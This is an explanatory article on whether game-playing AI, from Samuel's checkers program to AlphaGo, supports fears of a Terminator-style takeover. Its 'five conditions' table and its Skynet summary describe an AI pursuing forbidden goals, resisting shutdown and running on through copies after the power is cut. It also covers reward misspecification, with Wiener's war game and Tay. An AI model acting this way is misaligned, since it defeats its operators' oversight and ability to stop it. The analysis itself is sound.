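# From game-playing AI to killer robots: why people make the leap, and whether present AI justifies it

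## What a Terminator scenario is and what it would require

When a computer program beats a human champion at a difficult game, many people conclude that machines will soon be able to fight human beings and win. The usual picture of that future comes from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. A Terminator scenario is one in which a general AI turns against people and uses armed machines to kill or subdue them, as the computer system Skynet does in the films.

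The worry spread widely in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that audiences at AI researchers' lectures afterwards wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent and what this would mean for humanity's future. Plaat remarks in passing that answering the second question surely takes more than understanding game-playing programs.

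### The story in the films

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), an American company, Cyberdyne Systems, builds Skynet to run the country's strategic defences. Cyberdyne's computers first fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. Most of humanity dies, and machines hunt the survivors.

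In the films, the human resistance is close to winning this war in 2029 when Skynet sends a humanlike killing machine, a Terminator, back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. In the second film, a more advanced model tries to kill the leader as a boy, and a reprogrammed Terminator protects him.

In the story, people give Skynet its weapons before anything has gone wrong, and missiles do most of the killing, long before any walking robot appears. The television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) gave Skynet a game-playing precursor, a chess program called the Turk.

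### What "killer robot" can mean

"Terminator scenario" can mean a weapon that picks its own targets, a general AI that turns on people, or a humanoid soldier. Each can exist without the others, and much of the confusion in public debate comes from people switching between these meanings.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used "killer robots" in July 2026 to mean machines that select and attack a target without human control, according to Investor.bg's *Подготвят задвижвани с AI хуманоидни роботи за бойното поле*. The technical name for such a machine is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. After a person switches the weapon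 on, its sensors scan the surroundings and its software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the attack will happen.

An autonomous weapon needs very little intelligence. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* counts a landmine as a rudimentary one because the victim's footstep sets it off. Armed forces already use more elaborate ones, such as air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. These generally run on simple, rule-based software. Neither landmines nor air-defence systems can walk, hold a conversation or form a plan.

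Skynet is the model for the general AI that turns on people, and nothing of the kind has yet happened. Such a system would need neither a body nor weapons of its own. It could in principle run in a data centre and do harm through computer networks, equipment that other people built, or people it had deceived. It would not need to hate anyone either. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a think-tank report on the idea that machine intelligence may one day far exceed human intelligence, finds that nearly all serious writers on that idea reject the malevolent machine of the films. They worry instead about an indifferent machine that harms people because they are in the way of its goal, as builders might destroy an ants' nest. Eden wrote partly to defend the debate against ridicule, so the report is not a neutral survey, but its distinction between malice and indifference is useful.

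In February 2026 the San Francisco company Foundation delivered two humanoid soldier robots, both Phantom MK-1s, to Ukraine, initially to support reconnaissance at the front (Levytska, 2026, *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, citing an article in Time). The model can handle small arms, from pistols to M-16 rifles, but in Ukraine the two robots did non-combat work in logistics and reconnaissance. The trials exposed short battery life, poor protection against damp and dust, and too little strength for heavy loads (InternetUA, 2026, *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2*). The company says it supports military use only if a person keeps the final decision on force.

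The categories can overlap. In Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expected humanoids to go to war as early as 2027. He has also conceded that some time-critical situations will require fully autonomous decisions, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which relays a CNBC report. A Phantom that chose its own targets would be both a humanoid and an autonomous weapon, but it would not be Skynet. Pathak told Euronews that an AI bent on destroying humanity would use drones or nuclear weapons rather than 100,000 humanoids. He sells humanoids and has an interest in making them sound harmless in this respect, but the plot of *Terminator 2* supports his point, since Skynet attacks humanity with nuclear weapons.

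### Some vocabulary

Narrow AI is a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks. An email spam filter, for example, separates junk from real messages and can do nothing else. Champion game programs have been narrow too. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot play Go, and AlphaGo cannot play chess even at a basic level, according to O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*.

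General AI is a system that can handle most intellectual tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. A new office assistant has this kind of general ability, and might in one morning check an invoice, calm an angry customer and work out how to use a program nobody has explained. No sharp line separates narrow AI from general AI, and people who accept the same definition still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

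An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, observing the results as it goes. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example. When it hits a chair leg, it turns and carries on until it has covered the floor.

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to a higher reward become more likely. A dog learns to sit in much the same way when sitting earns it biscuits. In Plaat's description, the agent takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a positive or negative reward, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to supply a list of correct answers. The reward is just a number that measures how well the agent is doing, like points in a video game.

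The environment may be a simulator, which is software in which an agent can practise quickly, cheaply and without real consequences. Trainee pilots use flight simulators for the same reason. In a two-sided game the agent also needs an opponent. Self-play provides one by having the program play against copies of itself, so the opponent is always equally skilled. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that as soon as the learner discovers a small trick, the opponent uses it against the learner.

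Finally, transfer means using what a system has learned on one task to do better on another. Someone who can drive a car, for example, quickly learns to drive a van. The inference from games to war depends on transfer. AlphaGo's victory would have been alarming military news if its skill at Go had carried over to supply lines and ambushes, but without that transfer it showed only that the system could play Go well.

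### Why games suit machines

Go looks like a hard test of intelligence because people find it hard. Plaat puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>170</sup>, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for chess. Both games have too many positions to memorise, but this is less of an obstacle to a learning program than it seems, because board games have four features that most of life lacks: fixed rules, a clear score, unlimited practice and no harm from failure.

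The rules of Go fit into a few lines, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, and they do not change during play. A programmer can therefore write a simulator that gives the exact result of every move. The physical world in which robots work cannot be simulated this exactly. Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher then at Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the famous results had all come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said simulators could teach a robot arm basic physics but missed the details of touch, so learning to screw on a bottle cap still took practice with real bottles.

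A game also gives the learner a clear result. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, received plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Quanta Magazine contrasts this with a self-driving car, which would have to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in uncertain situations. Reducing all those goals to one number is hard, and a poorly chosen number can do damage. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter to engage people. According to Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, racist insults turned out to be the best way to maximise engagement. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day.

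Game-playing AI can also practice far more than a person can. Someone who played four games of chess a day for fifty years would finish about 73,000. A modern computer can easily simulate millions of moves per second in a classic board game, according to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), and many video games can run thousands of times faster than normal speed. At that speed, a program that plays against itself can generate a practically endless supply of examples.

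Losing a game also does no harm, because the program can start another. *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) counts this among the main attractions of games, since researchers can test ideas in them safely and cheaply before applying AI to, for instance, a real factory. A program that had to learn to drive by having accidents could not practice for long.

Hidden information, sometimes cited as another difference between games and life, seems to matter less. Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, yet in January 2017 the program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play. Poker still has fixed rules and is scored in money. Some practical problems also resemble games. In 2018, DeepMind's researchers thought protein folding might be one, because chemists know the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases. How many of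 the four features a task has is a better guide than whether it is called a game.

Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a guest article from the week the 2016 match ended, responded to the alarm by treating the machine's victory as a sign of narrowness. It argues that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task because they can shed every ability the task does not need, just as a hoe digs better than a hand-axe but cuts wood worse. The argument has considerable merit, but there are exceptions. AlphaZero used one general learning method and, once it had the rules of chess or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), quickly learned to beat the best programs that specialists had built for those games, so at least its method was less narrow than the argument suggests.

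### Five conditions for a Terminator scenario

A system could play every board game perfectly and still be no danger to anyone. A Terminator scenario requires all the conditions in the following table at once. These conditions are this reference's own breakdown of the films' story, not an established test from the research literature.

| Condition | What the system must have | An example of a system that meets it |
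|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Competence across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | It plans a campaign, writes the software for it and copes when the enemy does something new |
| Physical reach | Means of acting in the physical world | It keeps a fleet of machines moving, fuelled and repaired through weeks of mud and rubble |
| Access to force | Control of weapons, or of something that serves as one | Its launch orders go straight to the missiles, with no officer in between |
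| Purposes contrary to instructions | A goal that its operators did not give it or have forbidden | Its operators tell it to guard a border, and it sets about disarming their own army |
| Ability to continue when people try to stop it | Some way round the off switch | Engineers cut the power to its data centre, and copies elsewhere carry on |

The list omits self-awareness, which the films emphasize, because a machine with all five properties would be just as dangerous without any inner life. The machine also does not have to acquire every property itself. In *Terminator 2*, Congress and the military give it access to force because the earlier, narrower system had worked so well.

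These conditions describe one particular catastrophe, and a machine that is far from meeting them can still kill. A landmine has access to force but meets almost none of the other conditions, although it may be very hard to stop after a war.

A win at Go is not evidence that a machine meets most of the requirements in the table. AlphaGo controlled no weapons and needed a person to place its stones on the board. Its strangest moves were unexpected ways of pursuing the goal its makers had set, so they are not evidence of contrary purposes. There are arguments that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal, but they apply only to a machine that understands it can be switched off, and a Go program represents nothing beyond the game.

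The remaining condition is breadth, and winning a game can only be partial evidence of it. A win shows that a machine can find good long-range plans among more possibilities than anyone could list, and AlphaZero did this in several games with one learning method. But it had to train separately for each game, with fixed rules, a clear score, unlimited practice and no real consequences for losing.

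## Checkers, chess and the first warnings, 1950 to 1997

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, linked board games to war decades before the *Terminator* films, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), one of the founding papers of computer chess. Shannon conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would open the way to more significant ones. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, all of which he thought possible in the immediate future. Most were peaceful, such as machines to route telephone calls, translate languages or orchestrate a melody, but one would make "strategic decisions in simplified military operations".

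In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a popular article from the same year, Shannon explained that the purpose of studying computer chess was to develop techniques for more practical applications. People would use those techniques to write a separate program for each job. He did not suppose that a program would pick up a talent for strategy by playing chess, so engineers would have to make any transfer from chess to war.

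Shannon also described an early mistake about what can be inferred from a game result. In the nineteenth century, crowds watched the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a chess master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe guessed correctly that a person was operating it, partly because it sometimes lost and he believed a true machine would win every game. Shannon pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to build than one that always wins.

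### How a chess program picks a move

In principle a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. (The true figure is nearer 10<sup>106</sup>.)

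A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead, then estimates who is winning with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's version gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Black's total was then subtracted from White's. If White is a knight up and two pawns down, the pieces give White 3 − 2 = +1. If White also has six more legal moves than Black and one more weak pawn, the position scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = +1.1. Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates.

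The program then has to allow for the opponent. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the position after each of the nine combinations. In Shannon's example, the lowest scores for White's three options are +1, −7 and −6. The other six numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | What White can count on |
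|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best position in the table, +9, but only if Black made a mistake. The program assumes Black will choose the lowest number in each row, so it picks the row whose lowest number is highest, which is A. This is called minimax, because one side minimises the score and the other maximises it. To look further ahead, the program scores positions later in the game and works back one move at a time in the same way.

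A program can often skip part of this work by using a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once it has calculated that A guarantees +1 and that Black's first reply to B leads to −7, it can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. Pruning never changes the chosen move. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can search about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

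Shannon saw one serious weakness in the formula, which gives sensible answers only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take one back, White's score is briefly nine points too high. A good program therefore has to follow exchanges to the end before scoring the position.

### Samuel's program that learned

Shannon chose his weights by hand, but Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted a program that would find its own. He chose checkers because its simpler rules left more room to study learning. He demonstrated a learning program on television in February 1956. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, gave the details and reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program.

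One of Samuel's methods was to have the program store positions along with the scores that minimax had given them. If a stored score came from looking three moves ahead, and the program later reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions it played good openings, but Samuel rated it only a better-than-average novice.

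Samuel's other method adjusted the evaluation function. He supplied a list of 38 features of a checkers position, and the program used 16 at a time, each with a weight. The program had no outside information about which moves were good, so Samuel had it compare two of its own scores. It first gave each position an immediate score. At its next turn, it calculated a second score by searching several moves ahead. The second score was usually more reliable because it took in more of the game. Samuel called the difference between the two scores delta.

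Suppose the immediate score was +2 and the later score is +6. Delta is +4, so the immediate score was too low. A feature that had raised that score, such as freedom of movement, probably deserved more weight, and one that had lowered it, such as control of the centre, probably deserved less. Because a single case proves little, the program kept a running record of how often each feature's sign matched delta's. It gave the largest weight to the feature with the best record and reversed the sign of any feature that mismatched more often than it matched. Features that repeatedly ranked last went back to the reserve list.

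Samuel also had the program play against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights after each move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. When Alpha had collected three black marks for losing, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end.

Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12. It played very poorly for the first seven, and fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 called it "tricky but beatable". By the end it was a better-than-average player, although it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. After Samuel changed the procedure, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six in a second run. These scores do not measure its strength against people, since Alpha was playing a version of itself.

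People soon credited Samuel's checkers program with more than it had done. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left a false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. A team at Alberta solved the game in 2007 by proving that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

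### Wiener's warning about war machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a much darker lesson from the same checkers programs. He had helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, while working on an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, as Bynum relates in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. He gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it in May 1960.

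Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought checkers programs disproved the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the programs could beat their programmer, and their opponents found their play original. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control over them.

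Wiener then considered speed. A machine may finish a task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so criticism comes too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. An off switch does not help operators who do not know they need to use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

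Wiener then turned to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it properly would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would keep changing. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won, and if those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country.

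The machine in this argument does exactly what its score rewards, so any harm comes from a badly chosen score rather than from rebellion. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener advised people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

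Newspapers gave the warning headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Wiener was partly responsible, because he also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and wrote that the machine takeover predicted by the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. The rest of the paper gives much less support to this Skynet-like fear than to the warning about a badly scored war game.

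### Samuel's reply, and who was right

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

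Samuel had the better case on control, and the checkers results did not support Butler's prophecy. A person could lose to the program at checkers and still control it. Samuel's 1959 paper describes how he could manually return the program to an earlier state whenever its learning went wrong. The program could not resist this or even represent it, because it dealt only with board positions.

Samuel was also right that the goal came from him, as his own paper illustrates. He fixed by hand the part of the evaluation function that gave a higher score for having more pieces than the opponent. If he reversed its sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and further learning would only make it better at losing them.

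But this illustration also supports Wiener. A programmer who got the sign wrong by accident would have a machine that steadily improved at the wrong task, without having a will of its own or disobeying anyone. Samuel replied that the purpose belongs to the programmer, but Wiener had never denied that and was worried that the programmer might state the purpose badly.

Wiener also had the stronger argument about originality. In Samuel's first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel had written the rules for making these changes, but he had not put in the results and could not have listed them beforehand. The statistician I. J. Good made a related point against the claim that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. Homing missiles behave as if they had motives, as Good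 (1962) observed, and their lack of feeling does not protect their targets.

The forecasts Wiener gave in 1960 have a mixed record. Friends of his expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and he passed this on without endorsing it. The program Belle reached the rating of a United States master in 1983, 23 years later. Wiener also thought it quite likely that a government would let a learning program decide on a nuclear launch, but none is known to have done so.

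Samuel thought events had proved him right. In March 1981 he drafted comments on Wiener's work, calling Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). He admitted, though, that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. They had fallen short of them in factories, because hardly anyone in the early 1950s understood how much even menial work depends on vision, an early sign of what people now call Moravec's paradox. Samuel also endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that machines were dangerous because they embodied human "stupidities and shortcomings", a point similar to the warning about the badly scored war game.

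Wiener sounded more measured when U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might get the upper hand. He replied that the danger was real but essentially "intellectual laziness", since people did not realise what machines could and could not do. The press still linked the two subjects, and in October 1964 *Fortune* illustrated Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* with a picture of Samuel at a checkerboard.

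Wiener's point about purposes has lasted best. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, has returned to it to question the basic assumptions of his own field, as Holmes and Porayska-Pomsta (2022) describe in *Toward Ethical AIED*. Wiener's 1960 argument addresses two of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario. It explains how a machine could act against what its operators want, and how it could carry on because they notice too late. Wiener assumed the other three conditions, including that people would hand over the weapons.

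### *WarGames* and a presidential directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the US military replaces the crews in its missile silos with a computer, the WOPR, which constantly plays through nuclear wars. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into it by accident, finds a list of games that includes chess and "Global Thermonuclear War", and picks the latter. Officers mistake the computer's simulation for a Soviet attack, and the computer then tries to launch real missiles to win the game. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself, learns that some games have no winner, and finds that nuclear war is one of them.

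The WOPR closely resembles the machine Wiener described, trained on war games and pursuing a victory that its country does not want. The ending of WarGames is more hopeful than his argument, though. The computer learns that nobody wins only because its scoring counts mutual destruction as a failure, and Wiener worried that the scoring in a real machine might not count it that way.

The film did affect policy, but for a different reason. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. After looking into it, Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse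 than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting government telecommunications and computers. It gave the National Security Agency a leading role, which Congress cut back in 1987 after objections that it reached too far into civilian systems.

The directive addressed break-ins like the teenager's. Officials had found that outsiders could get into military networks, which was a plausible danger in 1983, but not that a computer like the WOPR might start a war to finish a game.

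### Deep Blue and the end of an assumption

Many researchers believed that a machine able to beat the best chess players would have to be generally intelligent. One of Shannon's reasons for studying the game was that a program that played skilfully would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), suggesting that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The same year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

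In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. It might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

The belief was understandable, though it wrongly assumed that there was only one way to play chess well. Searching every line is impossible, and human masters examine only a few good ones, so it was natural to think that a machine would need something like a master's judgement. People also tend to judge a machine's mind by what the same performance would indicate in a person.

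In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two. IBM's engineers improved it for a second match in New York in May 1997. The new version was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed purely for chess. In their paper *Deep Blue* (2002), three of its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, put its average speed in the match at about 126 million positions per second, with a peak of around 200 million.

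Deep Blue essentially used the method in Shannon's paper, minimax with an evaluation function. It relied on chess knowledge from people as well as speed. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, most of which the team had weighted by hand, and grandmasters had helped to prepare its openings. In that respect Deep Blue learned less than Samuel's weaker program, which had adjusted its own weights forty years before.

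Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last game to take the match 3½ to 2½. Simon and Newell's prediction had come true about thirty years late. Hofstadter's forecast was wrong in a more instructive way, because Deep Blue could beat the champion at chess but could not talk about poetry or anything else.

The reaction was anxious. Charles Krauthammer, a prominent American columnist, wrote about the match in *The Weekly Standard* under the headline "Be Afraid". He focused on the second game, in which Deep Blue had passed up a chance to win pawns and had slowly restricted Kasparov's pieces instead. This looked like judgement rather than calculation, and Krauthammer took the game as a sign of something like thought. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine, which IBM denied.

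This was the best evidence the alarmed side had, since nobody had expected a computer to play such a game, but it was still weak evidence of thought. A deep enough search can find a quiet move because the pawns turn out to be worth less than they look. Analysts also found that Kasparov had resigned in a position he could probably have drawn. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a bug made Deep Blue play a more or less random move in the first game, and Kasparov's camp looked for a deep reason behind it.

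Later events did not bear out the fear. IBM refused a rematch and retired Deep Blue, parts of which are now in museums. Chess programs kept improving until ordinary computers could beat world champions, but they improved only at chess. IBM's engineers applied what they had learned about dividing work among many processors to other kinds of computing, much as Shannon had hoped in 1950. Deep Blue acquired no new ability, because its special chips and its 8,000 features had no use outside chess.

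Deep Blue's method did not carry over even to Go, another board game. Go offers far more moves at each turn than chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for evaluating a position, because the stones are all alike and their value depends on distant parts of the board. In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, *The New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, as saying that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

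## Programs that taught themselves to play: Atari, Go and Dota 2, 2013 to 2019

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years after Hut's remark. It had learned to judge positions from examples and practice, without anyone writing the missing formula. Between 2013 and 2019, other programs learned to play video games in a similar way.

Samuel's checkers program had already learned by adjusting its own weights, but only for features that Samuel supplied. The newer programs used neural networks, which find their own features. A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, also called weights, that turns an input such as a picture into an output such as a move. During training, a computer compares the output with a better answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times.

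Gerald Tesauro had already combined a neural network with self-play in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that outplayed the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), many researchers concluded that the approach suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice made the program explore a wide range of positions. The program described in that paper, built at DeepMind, was strong evidence against that conclusion.

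### DeepMind's Atari player

The Atari 2600 was a home games console of the late 1970s and 1980s. DeepMind's program, DQN (deep Q-network), received the picture on the screen, the score and a list of the available joystick actions. Nobody told it what a ball or a spaceship was. Software shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It then gave the network the last four pictures together, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving.

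The network then produced a number, called a Q-value, for each possible action. There were four to 18 actions, depending on the game. The Q-value estimates how much reward the program will collect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. DeepMind had the program act at random, at first every time and later one time in ten, so that it would try actions it would not otherwise have chosen. The rest of the time, it chose the action with the highest Q-value.

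Q-learning is the rule that improves the estimates. Its simplest form is:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward the program just received, and "best next Q" is the highest Q-value in the next situation. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of each correction.

In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Q-value for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the next picture, the best action has a Q-value of 3.0. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new Q-value for moving left is 2.0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0) = 2.17. It rises because moving left turned out better than the program had estimated.

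Samuel's delta also used a later estimate to correct an earlier one. There are far too many pictures to keep a separate Q-value for each, so DQN used the difference between the two estimates to adjust the network's weights, which also changed its estimates for similar pictures. Over many repetitions, the estimates rise not only for actions that earn a reward directly but also for earlier actions that prepare for it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the trained network's estimate jumped as soon as an enemy appeared, peaked just before the torpedo hit, and then fell.

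DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, rather than learning from its experiences in the order they happened. If it had learned in order, then once moving left looked best, nearly all its new experience would have come from the left of the screen, and learning could have got stuck there.

In 2013 DeepMind tested its program on seven Atari games. The human scores in this table come from an expert player who had practised each game for about two hours. The last column uses a scale that DeepMind adopted in 2015, on which random play scores 0 and the human player scores 100.

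| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

DQN beat the expert at three games. Mnih and colleagues described its score of 53 on Beam Rider as close to human, which is too generous. They attributed its three worst results to those games' need for long-term strategy. DQN had practised much longer than the expert, for 10 million frames per game, or at least 46 hours at the console's normal speed.

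By February 2015 DeepMind had extended the test to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN did better than earlier learning programs on 43 of them and reached more than 75 on the human scale in over half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. When DeepMind switched off training on stored experience, DQN's performance fell severely.

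DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games but trained a new network for each one. A few games remained difficult for years, and Plaat notes that no system succeeded at a set of 57 games until 2020.

### AlphaGo

In Go, a program has to choose among about 250 legal moves at each turn, and it may not be clear for another hundred moves whether the choice was good. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of neural network that AlphaGo used to deal with this. A policy network gives each move a probability of being a good one, so the program can ignore most of the 250. A value network estimates who will win, the job that the hand-written evaluation function did in chess.

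DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through self-play. It trained a separate value network on self-play games to predict the winner. Even without looking ahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which simulated thousands of games.

AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position, follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, scores that position and passes the score back to every move along the way. The program has to divide its time between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each step it takes the move with the highest total of:

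average value + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

The average value is how well the move has done in the simulations so far. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this particular move, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The second part of the sum is a bonus for moves that the policy network recommends but the search has neglected. Suppose there have been 100 simulations and c is 1:

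| Move | Times tried (n) | Average value | P | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks with every attempt, so if B keeps doing slightly worse than A, the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

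AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, losing the fourth game.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned Go without using human games. DeepMind then removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported that AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go starting from random play.

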